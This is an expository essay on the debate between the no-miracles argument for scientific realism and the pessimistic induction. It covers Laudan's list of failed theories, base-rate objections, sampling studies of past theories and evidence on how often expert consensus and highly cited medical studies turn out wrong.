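Scientific realists rely mainly on the success of science. For example, quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light interacts with charged particles, predicts how strongly an electron acts as a magnet. Experiments agree with the prediction to better than one part in a billion. If nothing like an electron existed, this would be an extraordinary coincidence. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle", and the argument became known as the no-miracles argument. Dyck (2023), in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, sets it out in roughly these steps:

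1. A theory that is at least approximately true is very likely to succeed.
2. A theory that is not even approximately true is very unlikely to succeed.
3. Our best theories have succeeded.
4. So they are probably at least approximately true.

Laudan and most of his opponents call a theory successful if it has explained a wide range of things and made predictions that came true.

Bas van Fraassen replied in 1980 that the success of current theories should surprise nobody, because theories compete and scientists throw out the ones that fail. Norton objects in *Inductive Skepticism in Scientific Antirealism* (2026) that theories may be more likely to survive if they have got something right about the unobservable world, in which case survival would still be evidence of truth. Selection also doesn't explain what makes the predictions of quantum electrodynamics come true, though it does explain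 why the theories in textbooks are successful ones.

### Laudan's list

Laudan attacked the second step. His list of twelve successful theories includes phlogiston, caloric and the ether, as well as the crystalline spheres that ancient and medieval astronomers thought carried the planets, the streams of matter that electrified bodies supposedly gave off, the vital forces of physiology, and spontaneous generation. He said all twelve had been well confirmed, although their central terms refer to nothing that exists. He also guessed that for every highly successful past theory whose entities do exist, one could find half a dozen successful theories whose entities don't.

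This six-to-one ratio has become famous, but Laudan introduced it with "I daresay" and had not counted cases. He wrote that a proper test would take extensive sifting of the historical record, which he could not do in his paper.

He also cited geologists between about 1920 and 1960, who had a successful science of the Earth's structure. The continents they wrote about certainly exist, but they were badly wrong in thinking that continents do not move sideways. A theory can therefore be about real things and work well without being even approximately true. Other theories were about real things but worked badly. Atomic theories had so little success in chemistry that most eighteenth-century chemists gave up on atoms. This example is weaker evidence against the no-miracles argument, because those early theories also said many false things about atoms, and the argument's first step is only that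 approximately true theories will be successful.

Some of the twelve were not very successful by modern standards. Humoral medicine, for example, never predicted anything as surprising as the bright spot behind a disc. But later philosophers have compiled stricter lists, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reprints. Vickers's list has 20 entries, including Niels Bohr's prediction of the spectral lines of ionised helium. Bohr derived it from a model that physicists no longer accept, in which electrons circle the nucleus in fixed orbits. So the objection still holds under a stricter definition of success, although the stricter lists don't give a ratio either.

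### Two versions of the pessimistic induction

Laudan never called his argument an induction, as Norton notes. Putnam had used the term "meta-induction" in 1978, when he worried that just as no theoretical term from more than 50 years ago had turned out to refer to anything, none in use today would either. Philosophers now use "pessimistic induction" for two rather different arguments. One is a generalisation from a sample:

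1. Most successful theories of the past were false.
2. Current successful theories do not differ from them in any way that matters.
3. So most current successful theories are probably false.

The other uses past theories as counterexamples to the claim that success indicates truth. Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, gives it in this form:

1. Suppose that success is a reliable test for truth.
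2. Then most current successful theories are true.
3. Then most past theories are false, because they differ from current ones in significant ways.
4. But many of those past theories were successful.
5. So success is not a reliable test for truth.

If the generalisation works, a chemist should expect the current theory of combustion to be wrong, whereas if only the argument from counterexamples works, the chemist just loses one reason for thinking it right.

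The generalisation also seems to undermine itself. *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions* reports Jarrett Leplin's objection that the argument relies on current theories to show that past ones were false, yet its conclusion is that current theories are probably false too. If chemists are probably wrong about oxygen, it is unclear how they know that phlogiston does not exist. The argument from counterexamples avoids this problem because it assumes that current theories are true only to see what would follow.

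The argument can be partly repaired without assuming that the current theory is true. Suppose a field has accepted seven theories in turn, each of which contradicts all the others. At most one can be true, so at least six are false. But this doesn't show that the seventh is false. Someone trying keys in a lock stops at the one that opens it, so every earlier key will have failed. However, six wrong keys could equally well be followed by a seventh.

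Whether the argument from counterexamples works depends on how strong a claim the realist is making. The ether alone refutes the claim that every successful theory is true, but few realists would go that far. Mizrahi compares success to flying, which is a good sign that an animal is a bird although kiwis can't fly. Finding kiwis doesn't refute a claim about what is usually true. Refuting it requires some idea of how common the exceptions are, so this version of the argument depends on rates too. Mizrahi (2013), in *The pessimistic induction*, thinks the argument fails on every reading and that opponents of realism should abandon it.

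### The base-rate objection

Around 2000, Colin Howson found a mistake in the no-miracles argument. In *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*, Lewis (2001) independently found the same mistake on the other side of the debate, in the arguments of Putnam and Laudan. Magnus and Callender then argued that both sides had made it.

The no-miracles argument involves the same mistake as assuming that someone who tests positive for a rare disease is probably ill, when only one in 51 people who test positive is. A theory's success corresponds to the positive result, and its truth corresponds to having the disease. The first two steps of the argument describe how well success indicates truth, but they leave out what proportion of the theories scientists try are true. If that proportion is very low, most successful theories will be false.

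The same gap lets realists accept Laudan's estimate. If six out of seven successful theories in the past were false, success may have been a poor test of truth, or it may have been a good test that scientists applied to theories that were almost all false. In the table, every true theory succeeds and so do 5% of the false ones.

| | Past: one candidate in 121 is true | Present: one candidate in 11 is true |
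|---|---|---|
| Candidate theories | 1,210 | 1,210 |
| True and successful | 10 | 110 |
| False but successful | 60 | 55 |
| False and unsuccessful | 1,140 | 1,045 |
| Share of successful theories that are false | 86% | 33% |

Success is equally good evidence in both columns, since it multiplies the odds that a theory is true by 20. But six out of seven successful theories were false in the past, compared with one in three now, so someone who applied the past figure to the present would be far too pessimistic. These figures are invented, and the historical record doesn't rule out that successful theories are false as often now as they were in the past.

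The rate could also fall because the test improved. If the share of true candidates stayed at one in 121 but only 0.5% of false theories succeeded, there would be six successful false theories and ten successful true ones, so 37.5% of successful theories would be false. Realists who want to count only precise predictions of new phenomena as success are in effect trying to lower the false-alarm rate.

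To infer the present rate from the past one, the pessimist must assume that the share of true candidates and the quality of the test have changed little. Dyck describes how the share could change. If epidemiologists found that a rare disease mainly affected children of Scandinavian descent, they could test only those children, and a positive result would be much more likely to be right. Scientists may similarly have become better at choosing which theories to test.

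Magnus and Callender doubt that anyone can find out what share of current theories are true. A random sample of past theories would reveal it only if the share were the same among past and current theories. Anyone who already knew the share would not need either argument. They suspect that both arguments remain persuasive because people tend to ignore base rates, as many physicians do with the disease test, and because knowing about the mistake does not make it feel wrong.

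### Can realists do without a base rate?

The philosopher Stathis Psillos has used a puzzle from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman to argue that it is sometimes reasonable to ignore base rates. In the puzzle, a cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident in a city where 85% of the cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time says the cab was blue. Most people put the chance that she is right at 80%, but it is 41%, because there are so many green cabs for her to mistake for blue ones.

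Psillos gave three reasons for trusting a successful theory anyway, and Dyck rejects them all:

- Truth explains why a theory succeeds and falsity does not, so it does not matter how rare true theories are. But being ill also explains a positive test, while being healthy does not, and a doctor who therefore ignored the rarity of the disease would wrongly diagnose 50 people for every one who was ill.
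- Scientists who know that true theories are rare will be cautious about accepting one. But even if only 1% of false theories got past them, a successful theory would have just a 9% chance of being true if one candidate in 1,000 were true.
- Following the base rates would be unfair, like a court that held the green company liable in every such case when its cabs were responsible for only 59% of the accidents. But a court that always believed the witness would hold the blue company liable every time, when it was responsible for 41%.

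Another reply, which Devitt gives in *The “No-Miracles Argument” Does Not Commit the Base-Rate Fallacy*, is that realists are defending only well-established theories, not all candidate theories. Well-established theories have passed thorough testing and become part of the scientific consensus. All of them are successful, because otherwise they would not be well established. Devitt compares them to chefs with three Michelin stars. Someone might argue that training at certain leading schools best explains these chefs' success. This might be a bad argument, but it makes no claim about how often other chefs succeed, so it does not neglect a base rate for chefs in general.

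Devitt is probably right that many realists did not reason like the physicians with the disease test. But his defence leaves the conclusion with little support. He more or less admits this, since he thinks the no-miracles argument is weak for other reasons. If every well-established theory is successful, whether true or false, then success cannot help anyone tell which are true. Realists were trying to establish the share of true theories in this group.

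A more promising approach is to estimate the base rate from how often theories succeed. Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann proposed this in 2018, and Nyström (2025), in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, defends it. Suppose scientists in some field have tested 1,000 theories and 300 of them succeeded. If at most 5% of false theories succeed, false theories can account for no more than 50 of the successes, even if all 1,000 theories are false. At least 250 of the successful theories must therefore be true. In general,

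P(true) ≥ P(successful) − P(successful | false)

Here at least 25% of the tested theories are true, and at least five out of six successful theories are true. If true theories always succeed and the overall success rate is more than twice the rate for false theories, a successful theory is more likely to be true than false.

The calculation is correct, but both its numbers are hard to estimate. The success rate must include theories that failed their tests, which few people remember. The 5% is an assumption that Laudan meant his examples to challenge. If 20% of false theories succeeded, up to 200 of the 300 successes could be false. Dyck adds that scientists discard obviously bad ideas before testing them, so the false theories they test are more likely to succeed than false theories in general.

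Florian Boge raises a more basic question about why the success of other theories in a field should tell us anything about a new one. Even if some weather forecasters in ancient Greece had done fairly well, he says, we would want to know something about a new forecaster's methods before expecting the same. Nyström argues that this does not make the approach invalid. Two people who accept the 5% figure but start with different expectations can keep counting as scientists test more theories, and their estimates should converge. That may take a long time in fields where scientists test few theories.

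### The turnover objection

Even a complete and accurate count of past theories could mislead, as Marc Lange pointed out in 2002. Saatsi illustrates this with a company whose ten-seat board has changed 240 times in ten years. If all the changes were to one seat and the other nine members stayed throughout, a new member would be wrong to conclude from the number of changes that most of the board will soon be gone.

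The same could be true of science. Imagine ten fields, nine of which have each held a single true theory throughout their history. The tenth has discarded 27 false theories and now holds a 28th, which may or may not be true. At least 27 of the 37 theories these fields have held, or 73%, are false. Yet at every point in their history, including now, at least nine of the ten theories they held were true.

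Counting every theory ever held gives a lot of weight to fields that often replace their theories. The tenth field contributes 28 theories to the total, whereas a field whose first theory was true contributes one. Laudan's list has this problem to a mild degree, since it includes two theories of heat and two ether theories.

Lange's remedy is to ask what share of accepted theories were false at each moment. The pessimist then has to show that, at most times in the past, most of the theories scientists accepted at the time were false. This is harder to establish than the claim that most theories ever accepted were false, but people could investigate it by taking textbooks from 1750, 1800, 1850 and so on, and working out what share of the theories in each has since failed.

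### Was it ever a statistical argument?

Saatsi thinks Lange and Lewis both misunderstood Laudan, who was using past theories as counterexamples, not predicting what would happen to current ones. It makes sense to ask how likely an event, such as losing a seat on a board, is in the next year, but being false is not an event, since a theory can be false for centuries without anyone replacing it.

This exposes a weakness in the example of the ten fields. The nine stable theories are true by assumption, but in practice we would know only that nobody had replaced them. If success is not evidence of truth, realists need some other reason to think that a long-lived theory is true, and Saatsi knows of no developed argument that provides one. Survival alone is not enough, since Newton's theory of gravity lasted for more than 200 years before it was replaced.

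Saatsi argues against Lewis that nobody can say which theories belong in the calculation. The past column of the table contains 1,140 theories that were both false and unsuccessful, and without them success would not look like a good test of truth. A real list of such theories might include only proposals by eminent scientists, everything published in a journal, or every idea that anyone had and dropped, and each choice would give a different false-alarm rate.

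This is a serious problem, but it does not completely rescue the argument from counterexamples. The final step, that success is not a reliable test, is ambiguous. If a reliable test is one that few false theories pass, the step does not follow, because in the table only 5% of false theories pass, yet most successful past theories are false. If a reliable test is one where most theories that pass are true, success was unreliable in the past, but whether it is unreliable now again depends on whether the mixture of theories has changed. Saatsi accepts that the argument would hold even if current theories were all likely to be true. The argument is therefore a good reply to anyone who says that success indicates truth equally well at all times, but it doesn't show that any current theory is false.

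Dyck also criticizes realists who avoid the base-rate objection by treating the no-miracles argument as a search for the best explanation of success, with no probabilities involved. They then need to explain the success of phlogiston and the ether. The obvious explanation is that there were so many false theories that a few were bound to succeed by chance, but these realists can't consistently accept it while rejecting the same kind of explanation for the success of current theories.

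### Wholesale and retail arguments

Magnus and Callender suggest giving up on the debate in this form. They call an argument "wholesale" if it is about all or most of the things that scientists in mature fields believe exist, and "retail" if it is about one particular thing, such as neutrinos. The no-miracles argument and the pessimistic induction are both wholesale. Physicists settled the retail dispute about atoms by looking at specific calculations and experiments, not by working out how often theories about tiny particles turn out to be true. Even Max Planck, once a forceful opponent of atoms, changed his mind.

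Retail arguments can involve base rates too, but people can often measure them. When physicists were looking for the W particle, which is involved in radioactive decay, they needed to know how often other processes would produce events that looked like a W. They could calculate this from separately tested theories of other particles. There is no similar way to find out how often a false theory looks like a true one.

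Magnus and Callender argue that a list of the features that made it reasonable to believe in atoms might be too long and complicated to be useful. They are replying to the idea that any good retail argument could be turned into a wholesale one by listing such features and trusting every theory that has them.

Psillos similarly objects in the Stanford Encyclopedia that the pessimistic induction ignores the evidence for current theories. If only scientists' past errors mattered, Einstein's theory of gravity would be as likely to fail as the crystalline spheres were, although the evidence for it is enormously better. Norton considers it absurd to ask astronomers to doubt that the Earth goes round the Sun because Ptolemy thought otherwise. He thinks past failures are a reason to examine the evidence for a theory carefully, but are much weaker evidence than the results of that examination.

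This is good advice for people who can examine the evidence, but it helps others less. Someone with no training in physics who wonders whether dark matter exists has to decide how far to trust physicists, and physicists' record on similar questions is one of the few things such a person can check. That record is much more useful than the record of all science since Ptolemy.

### Rivals that nobody has thought of

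In 2006 the philosopher Kyle Stanford proposed a different induction, about theorists rather than theories. Scientists often argue for a theory by ruling out its rivals, which works only if the true theory is among the ones they have considered. Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists accepted and that the evidence of the time supported just as well. Scientists today are probably failing to think of such theories too.

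In 1880, for example, the ether was the best explanation anyone had thought of for how light travels through space, and no one had yet thought of the right one.

Allowing for explanations that nobody has thought of can greatly reduce a scientist's confidence in a theory. Suppose a physicist has four possible explanations for something, gives each a 20% chance, and leaves 20% for all the unknown ones. Experiments then rule out three of the four. If the unknown explanations would fit the results as well as the remaining one does, the physicist should now give the remaining one a 50% chance and leave 50% for the unknown ones. A physicist who had forgotten to allow for unknown explanations would be certain that the remaining one was right.

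Norton replies to Stanford that scientists may be missing a better theory, but this possibility does not show that they are. He also cites Elay Shech, who looked for something shared by past and present scientists that would justify the induction from past to present. Shech considered their methods, personal traits and kinds of explanation, and found that these all vary too much between fields and periods. This seems right as an objection to a conclusion about all of science, but it is weaker against narrow comparisons, such as one between two generations of physicists who both argued by ruling out alternatives.

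The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the further difficulty that an alternative nobody has thought of is a serious threat only if it is radically different from the current theory. If new theories usually keep most of the content of old ones, the unknown alternatives may be improved versions of what scientists already believe.

Stanford's argument can still be useful when applied to individual theories. It suggests asking whether the case for a theory depends on ruling out rivals, and how hard people have looked for others. The measurements that led physicists to accept atoms ruled out rivals, but they also gave consistent figures for the weight and size of atoms, which is harder to explain if there are no atoms.

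### Did the right parts survive?

Many realists now accept that successful theories can be badly wrong and defend only parts of them. On this view, called selective realism, a successful prediction supports only the claims that scientists needed in order to make it. Philip Kitcher and Psillos developed versions of this view in the 1990s. Both argued that the parts of failed theories responsible for their successes usually survive in later theories.

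Vickers has proposed a test for whether a successful prediction depended on a given claim. If a weaker claim that follows from it would have given the same prediction, the success does not support the stronger one. For example, the bright spot behind a disc follows from the assumption that light spreads, adds up and cancels out as waves do. An ether would make light behave this way, but the prediction does not require one. Physicists later abandoned the ether but kept the assumption about waves. Psillos had earlier argued that the successes of the caloric theory did not depend on heat being a substance.

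It is not clear how far the claim should be weakened. A still weaker claim, that light obeys certain equations, is also enough to derive the bright spot. Vickers worries that his test might leave realists with only the mathematics, which is roughly what Poincaré thought survived. Other philosophers have looked for cases that selective realism cannot handle, and Dana Tulodziecki argues that the nineteenth-century theory that bad air causes disease is one.

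Laudan warned in 1981 that if tests support only some parts of a theory, a highly successful theory may contain central claims that nobody has any reason to believe. Selective realists have in effect accepted this. They can explain why the ether theory worked, but they agree that its success was no reason to believe in the ether.

Stanford objects that selective realism benefits from hindsight. Realists use current theories to decide which parts of an old theory were true, and they may also use them, perhaps without noticing, to decide which parts were responsible for its success. If so, it is no surprise that the two sets of parts match. Psillos replies that historians can work out how a theory made its predictions without considering what replaced it. This is possible in principle, but the evidence on hindsight bias suggests that historians would find it difficult, and that intending to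 be fair would not be enough.

Better evidence would come from scientists who separated the parts of a theory before it failed. Maxwell partly did this in 1878 by treating the wave equation separately from the question of what light is, although he was still sure the ether existed.

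## Is the past a fair sample for judging present theories?

Laudan found his twelve theories, and Vickers his twenty, by looking for theories that had worked but were false. Mizrahi, in *Historical Inductions*, objects to drawing general conclusions from such lists because they are not random samples. He makes the same objection to the eight sequences of theories that Stanford uses to show that scientists fail to think of alternatives. Mizrahi has tried to draw a random sample, which would give every theory in the population the same chance of selection. The philosopher Ludwig Fahrbach thinks that even a perfect sample of old theories would be a poor guide to the best current ones, because scientists have tested those so much more.

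### Random samples from reference books

In 2013 Mizrahi searched for the word "theory" in four Oxford reference works: dictionaries of biology, chemistry and physics, and a companion to the history of modern science. He picked 40 of the results with a random number generator and sorted them by whether scientists still accept them. He later repeated the exercise in *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, leaving out the biology dictionary and also searching for "entity" and "posit" (something a theory assumes to exist).

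| | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Results found | 124 | 1,046 |
| Drawn at random | 40 | 40 |
| Accepted | 29 | 32 |
| Abandoned | 6 | 3 |
| Debated | 5 | 5 |

The abandoned items in the second sample were the ether, absolute space and epigenesis. The debated ones included superstrings and the multiverse.

Samples of 40 are big enough for Mizrahi's purpose. With six abandoned theories out of 40, the 95% confidence interval is about 6% to 30%, so it is very unlikely that most of the 124 search results were abandoned theories. But these search results poorly represent all the theories scientists have ever accepted.

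*A few thoughts on Moti Mizrahi's "The Pessimistic Induction"* (2015) notes that three of the four books appear to be guides to current science, which are less likely to include discarded theories. Suppose scientists have abandoned 600 of 1,000 accepted theories, and a modern dictionary has entries for 90% of the survivors but only 5% of the abandoned ones. It will contain 360 surviving theories and 30 abandoned ones. A random sample of its entries would suggest a failure rate of about 8%, when the true rate is 60%. Mizrahi's second sample gave 7.5%. Mizrahi points out that the chemistry and physics dictionaries do have entries on discarded theories, but a random sample of theories requires each one to have an equal chance of selection.

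The search terms also select theories poorly. The second sample includes oxidation, which is a process, and ionization energy and electric potential, which are measurable quantities. None of these is a theory that could fail as the ether theory did. The sample also includes polar bonds, covalent bonds, valence bonds and molecular orbitals, which all come from the theory of chemical bonding, so one success counts four times. Scientists keep coining terms for a successful theory as long as they work on it, whereas they stopped coining terms for phlogiston in the eighteenth century.

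Some of Mizrahi's classifications are doubtful too, though correcting them would help his argument. He counts epigenesis as abandoned. This is the idea that an embryo's organs form gradually instead of being there in miniature from the start, and its supporters won that debate. He lists jumping genes as debated, but biologists have accepted for decades that some stretches of DNA move within the genome.

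Even with a perfect sample, researchers would count false theories as successes if nobody had yet discovered the errors in them. Researchers in 1880 who drew their sample from the reference works of the time would have counted the ether as a success.

### Searching the journals

Mizrahi also searched a publisher's journals for "posit" and related words. Fifty results from the life sciences yielded 32 things that scientists currently accept or discuss, including red blood cells and El Niño, and 50 from physics yielded 42. He compares these totals with Laudan's 12 and Vickers's 20, and argues that abandoned posits should outnumber current ones if most theories fail. But Laudan's list is only as long as he chose to make it. And the articles all dated from 1982 or later, so they would mostly discuss current ideas even if scientists later abandoned them all.

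Mizrahi also tracked the use of words in JSTOR, an archive of academic journals. "Oxygen" became much more common in biology articles after 1800 while "phlogiston" nearly vanished, and since 1995 more than half of the physics articles each year have contained the word "field". However, "field" also occurs in phrases such as "field of research", and Mizrahi chose the successful words knowing they had succeeded.

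He adds that oxygen and molecules have been part of science for more than two centuries, whereas phlogiston lasted from about 1703 to 1780 and caloric from about 1783 to 1850. He argues that nothing would have lasted so long if the history of science were a graveyard. This is a good reply to the view that every theory fails, but most theories could fail while a few last for centuries.

### The growth of science

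Fahrbach, in *Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science*, starts from the number of scientific articles published each year, which has doubled every 15 to 22 years for three centuries. If the number of articles is a rough measure of scientific work, then

share of all work done in the last t years = 1 − 1/2^(t/d)

where d is the doubling time. With a doubling time of 20 years, scientists have done three quarters of all their work in the last 40 years. Fahrbach calculated that, as of about 2010, they had done at least 80% of it since 1950 and at least 95% since 1915.

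Scientists had dropped all twelve theories on Laudan's list more than 100 years before Fahrbach wrote, so those failures belong to the first 5% of scientific work. Fahrbach concludes that the list is unrepresentative and suggests drawing the history of science on a timeline where the length of each period is proportional to the work done in it. On this timeline, the changes in the theory of light, all from before the 1930s, are crowded at the start, and a long period of stability follows.

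Laudan's example of the geologists, which is not on the list, is more recent. They did not give up the idea that the continents are fixed until the 1960s.

Growth in the number of theories can also make failure look rarer than it is, because recent theories have had less time to fail. Suppose the number of theories that scientists accept each year doubles every 20 years, and each theory fails exactly 60 years after they accept it. At any moment, the only failed theories will be those accepted more than 60 years earlier, which are 1/2³, or 12.5%, of all the theories ever accepted. A random sample of all accepted theories would therefore make theories look fairly safe, even though every one of them will fail. Researchers can avoid this problem by taking the theories that scientists accepted in a particular decade and counting how many survive the next 60 years.

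Fahrbach would reply that the number of tests a theory has survived matters more than its age. In *Scientific Revolutions and the Explosion of Scientific Evidence*, Fahrbach argues that the best current theories have passed far more tests, and more varied and precise ones, than any theory that failed. Scientists rarely set out to test a theory they already accept, but they often test it incidentally by using it:

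- By 2013 chemists had registered 75 million substances. Each was a mild test of the periodic table, which limits what properties a substance can have.
- Geologists have used satellite positioning since the 1980s to measure how the continents move. They mainly wanted details, but the measurements could have contradicted plate tectonics and did not.
- In 2005 two teams confirmed E = mc² to within 0.00004%, an accuracy 55 times better than that of the best earlier test. This was a deliberate check of an accepted theory.

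He admits that extra data does not help every field. Economists have collected huge amounts of data without finding very successful theories for large parts of their subject, and psychologists' results are spread over many small theories. He also leaves out fundamental physics, because some of its best-tested theories seem to contradict each other and observation may never decide between some rival theories. This is a big exception, since the ether was part of the fundamental physics of its day.

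### Have the best-tested theories really been stable?

Fahrbach's examples of the best current theories include evolution, the germ theory of disease, the claim that all organisms consist of cells, and the claim that there was an ice age 20,000 years ago. He says that practically no theory this successful has failed in the last 50 to 80 years. But a refuted theory would not be among today's best, so a sample drawn from today's best theories will contain no failures. A fair test has to start with theories that were well supported in 1950, say, and follow them forward.

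Fahrbach looked at the fields where the theories on Laudan's list had failed and found that the present theories of combustion, heat, static electricity and the motion of the planets have all been stable for decades. Laudan chose these fields because something had gone wrong in them, so they should not be unusually stable. Fahrbach also cites Jeremy Butterfield, who compared seven astronomy textbooks written over four decades and found that they largely agreed about how the universe expanded and cooled. Seven books on one subject are a small sample, but the method is sound.

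Fahrbach also looked for highly successful theories that had failed recently and found no convincing examples. However, he had to judge for himself how successful each failed theory had been, already knowing that it had failed. Someone who knows that continents move can easily decide that the evidence for fixed continents was never very strong. Fahrbach has no agreed measure of success and says he relies on intuition, so hindsight bias could affect his result.

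### Could earlier scientists have said the same?

In *Pessimism, Optimism, and the Exponential Growth of Science*, Wray (2018) thinks realists like Fahrbach tacitly claim a privileged position for our own time. His main objection is that earlier generations could have made the same argument and would have been wrong.

Fahrbach's own formula supports this objection, because the share of recent work depends only on the doubling time, not on the date. With a doubling time of 20 years, 82% of all scientific work done by 1900 came after 1850, about when scientists gave up caloric. A physicist in 1900 could have dismissed phlogiston and caloric as mistakes from the early days of science and felt safe in believing in the ether, which physicists later abandoned too.

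Fahrbach replies that scientists in 1900 could not have pointed to a long period in which none of the best theories in any field had failed, since the failures on Laudan's list are spread fairly evenly over the time before then. He also accuses his opponents of assuming what they need to prove, which is that the evidence for our theories is not much better than the evidence for the theories of 1900. The optimists of 1900 were wrong because theories failed after 1900, but without that assumption their mistake is no guide to whether optimists today are wrong.

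He then imagines scientists in 2200 who have hundreds of kinds of telescope and have sequenced the genome of every species. Hardly anyone would expect their best theories to fail because the phlogiston theory did. So some increase in evidence must be big enough to make the old failures irrelevant, even if scientists in 2400 will think those in 2200 had very little.

Wray's objection shows that the growth of science does not by itself make current theories safe, but not that they will fail. Nobody has a way to calculate whether the increase in evidence since 1900 is big enough to make them safe, and Fahrbach falls back on the claim that the burden of proof is on the pessimists. That may be a fair rule for a debate, but it does not help someone decide how much to trust a theory.

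The best evidence for optimism is therefore the recent stability, if it is real. In his earlier paper, Fahrbach names nine stable theories as examples. Even if someone had picked them at random in 1950, the survival of all nine would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 28% at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is low would take a much longer list, chosen without knowing which theories survived.

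### The relative pessimistic induction

Park (2019) names two forms of pessimism in *The Absolute and Relative Pessimistic Inductions*. The absolute version is the familiar argument from the failure of successful past theories. The relative version, which he attributes to Wray and Mario Alai, is that past theories failed even though they were more successful than their predecessors, so the same advantage will not save present theories. Alai points out that knowledge and methods improved greatly between AD 100 and 1700, but people in 1700 still believed many wrong theories.

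Park answers both versions by saying that pessimists must decide which past theories they mean. The theories that scientists discarded before the twentieth century were too different from ours to be a guide. Those accepted during the twentieth century are similar enough, but most of them have not failed. Park says that a 20-year-old worried about catching a disease should look at how it has affected 18-year-olds rather than five-year-olds.

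He is right that similar cases are a better guide, but he sorts the theories in a way that favours his conclusion. His older group contains only discarded theories, so all of them failed by definition. His recent group includes the oxygen theory, which dates from the eighteenth century and counts as recent only because it survived. He should have grouped theories by when scientists first accepted them.

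Park also argues that a small improvement can make a big difference. Water doesn't boil at 98 °C or 99 °C, but it does at 100 °C. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that slightly better theories must fail because slightly worse ones did. But unlike the boiling point of water, the amount of evidence that makes a theory safe is unknown.

Park considers the objection that science may have no boiling point, because better theories could replace accepted ones forever. He replies that a theory with infinitely many rivals would have zero probability from the start, so past failures could not make pessimism any more reasonable. This reply works only if all the rivals are equally likely, which pessimists do not have to accept.

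### Does dropping a theory mean that it was wrong?

So far, both sides have mostly treated abandonment as a sign of error. Wray (2019), in *Discarded theories*, explains why scientists might drop theories for other reasons. A theory represents only some features of the world, which scientists select to suit their questions. As they move on to phenomena that the theory was not designed for, they eventually need a different one. Wray expects this to happen to many current theories too, and thinks it is often a sign that science is healthy.

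Max Planck was trying to extend classical physics to the radiation from hot objects when he treated energy as if it came in small packets, as a mathematical convenience. His work led other physicists to see that classical physics could not explain this radiation, though it still works for designing bridges.

If Wray is right, counting abandoned theories overstates how often scientists were wrong. His forecast would also be less alarming, because scientists could replace the current theory of atoms without concluding that atoms do not exist. Mizrahi similarly objects that scientists have abandoned some successful theories for reasons other than thinking them false.

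Changing interests do not explain very well why scientists abandoned the most famous failed theories. Chemists were still interested in burning when they gave up phlogiston, and physicists still wanted to know how light crosses empty space when they gave up the ether. Anyone who counts failed theories should record separately whether scientists still use a theory and whether the things it describes exist.

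### Is there one scientific method with a track record?

Pessimists who cite science's poor track record against present theories assume that the record describes something past and present scientists share, most obviously the scientific method. In *Optimism about the Pessimistic Induction*, Roush argues that pessimists must show both that our predecessors' unreliability is relevant to our own reliability and that people who doubt their own reliability should become less confident in their theories. She defends the second claim but thinks pessimists have not made their overall case.

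Realists often reply that scientific methods have improved. Fahrbach warns that this reply is not enough by itself, because methods were also improving when earlier theories failed, so a pessimist can answer as Wray did.

Norton objects to the pessimists on the grounds that nobody has found a relevant feature shared by scientists in all fields and periods. This is also a problem for sweeping optimism. If chemists and economists do not share a method, the success of the periodic table is little reason to trust a theory of inflation.

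Narrower practices can have track records even if science as a whole does not. In the nineteenth century, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier inferred unknown planets from unexplained motions of known ones. He predicted Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and observers found it in 1846. He also proposed a planet called Vulcan to explain Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan does not exist. Someone could collect all the cases where astronomers inferred an unseen body from such motions and count how many of the bodies were found. That count would help in judging a new claim of the same type, but not in judging germ theory.

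### Which past theories to compare with

A pessimist who wants to cast doubt on the periodic table needs past theories that failed after passing a comparable number and variety of tests, and phlogiston theory is not one of them. An optimist needs to select theories that were already that well tested several decades ago, without regard to what happened next, and show that few of them failed. Fahrbach's stable theories may fit this description, but nobody has drawn such a sample.

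Optimists and pessimists disagree much less about theories that scientists have only recently accepted. Fahrbach thinks that scientists usually accept a theory when its success is only moderate, and that practically all the theories that later failed had reached only that level. On his account, a new theory with few tests behind it belongs with the theories that sometimes fail, even if the periodic table is safe. He does not estimate how often such theories fail, but he mentions a review in which later research contradicted 16% of 49 highly cited clinical studies and found weaker effects for another 16%.

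## How often has an expert consensus turned out to be wrong?

There is no accepted figure for how often theories backed by expert consensus turn out to be wrong. Researchers have studied narrower categories, mainly published findings and medical practices, and found failure rates from about one in eight to nearly two in three.

Theories are hard to count. In Mizrahi's random sample from reference books, chemical bonding counted four times. It is also hard to know which theories had a consensus, because until recently hardly anyone surveyed scientists. Nobody polled physicists about the ether in 1880, so historians have to guess the level of agreement from textbooks, letters and articles such as Maxwell's. Surveys can go wrong too. Coda Story describes a trial run for the Institute for Ascertaining Scientific Consensus, which Vickers wants to set up, in which respondents were asked about the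 colour of grass and ended up arguing about whether grass really has a colour. Any count will also miss errors that nobody has noticed yet.

Popular lists are even less help. Slate Star Codex's *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* (2017) checked the first ten names on a widely shared list of scientists whose colleagues supposedly ridiculed them before they were vindicated, and found the list's claims not very impressive.

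### Highly cited medical studies

The review of 49 clinical studies that Fahrbach mentions is Ioannidis (2005), *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research*. It covers every original study of a treatment or preventive measure published in leading medical journals between 1990 and 2003 and cited more than 1,000 times. Of the 49 studies, 45 claimed that the treatment worked, and Ioannidis's percentages refer to those 45.

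For each study, he looked for other research on the same question that was of comparable size or had a better design. He called a study contradicted if the later research found no benefit, and called its effect too strong if the later benefit was at most half as large, did not last, or applied to fewer patients. Of the 45 studies, seven were contradicted and seven had effects that were too strong (16% each). Twenty held up, and nobody had properly retested the other 11. Excluding those 11 raises the share of contradicted studies from 16% to 21%, and the share with either problem from 31% to 41%.

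Five of the six studies without random assignment were later contradicted or found to have overstated the effect, compared with nine of the 39 randomised trials. In one of the six, researchers followed 48,470 nurses and concluded that hormone therapy after the menopause protects against heart disease. A randomised trial of 16,608 women later found that the therapy increases the risk.

Ioannidis also matched each famous study with a less cited one from the same journal and year. Later research contradicted or weakened 26% of the positive claims in the less cited studies, which is not significantly different from the 31% for the famous ones. So how often other scientists cited a finding was a poor predictor of whether it would hold up.

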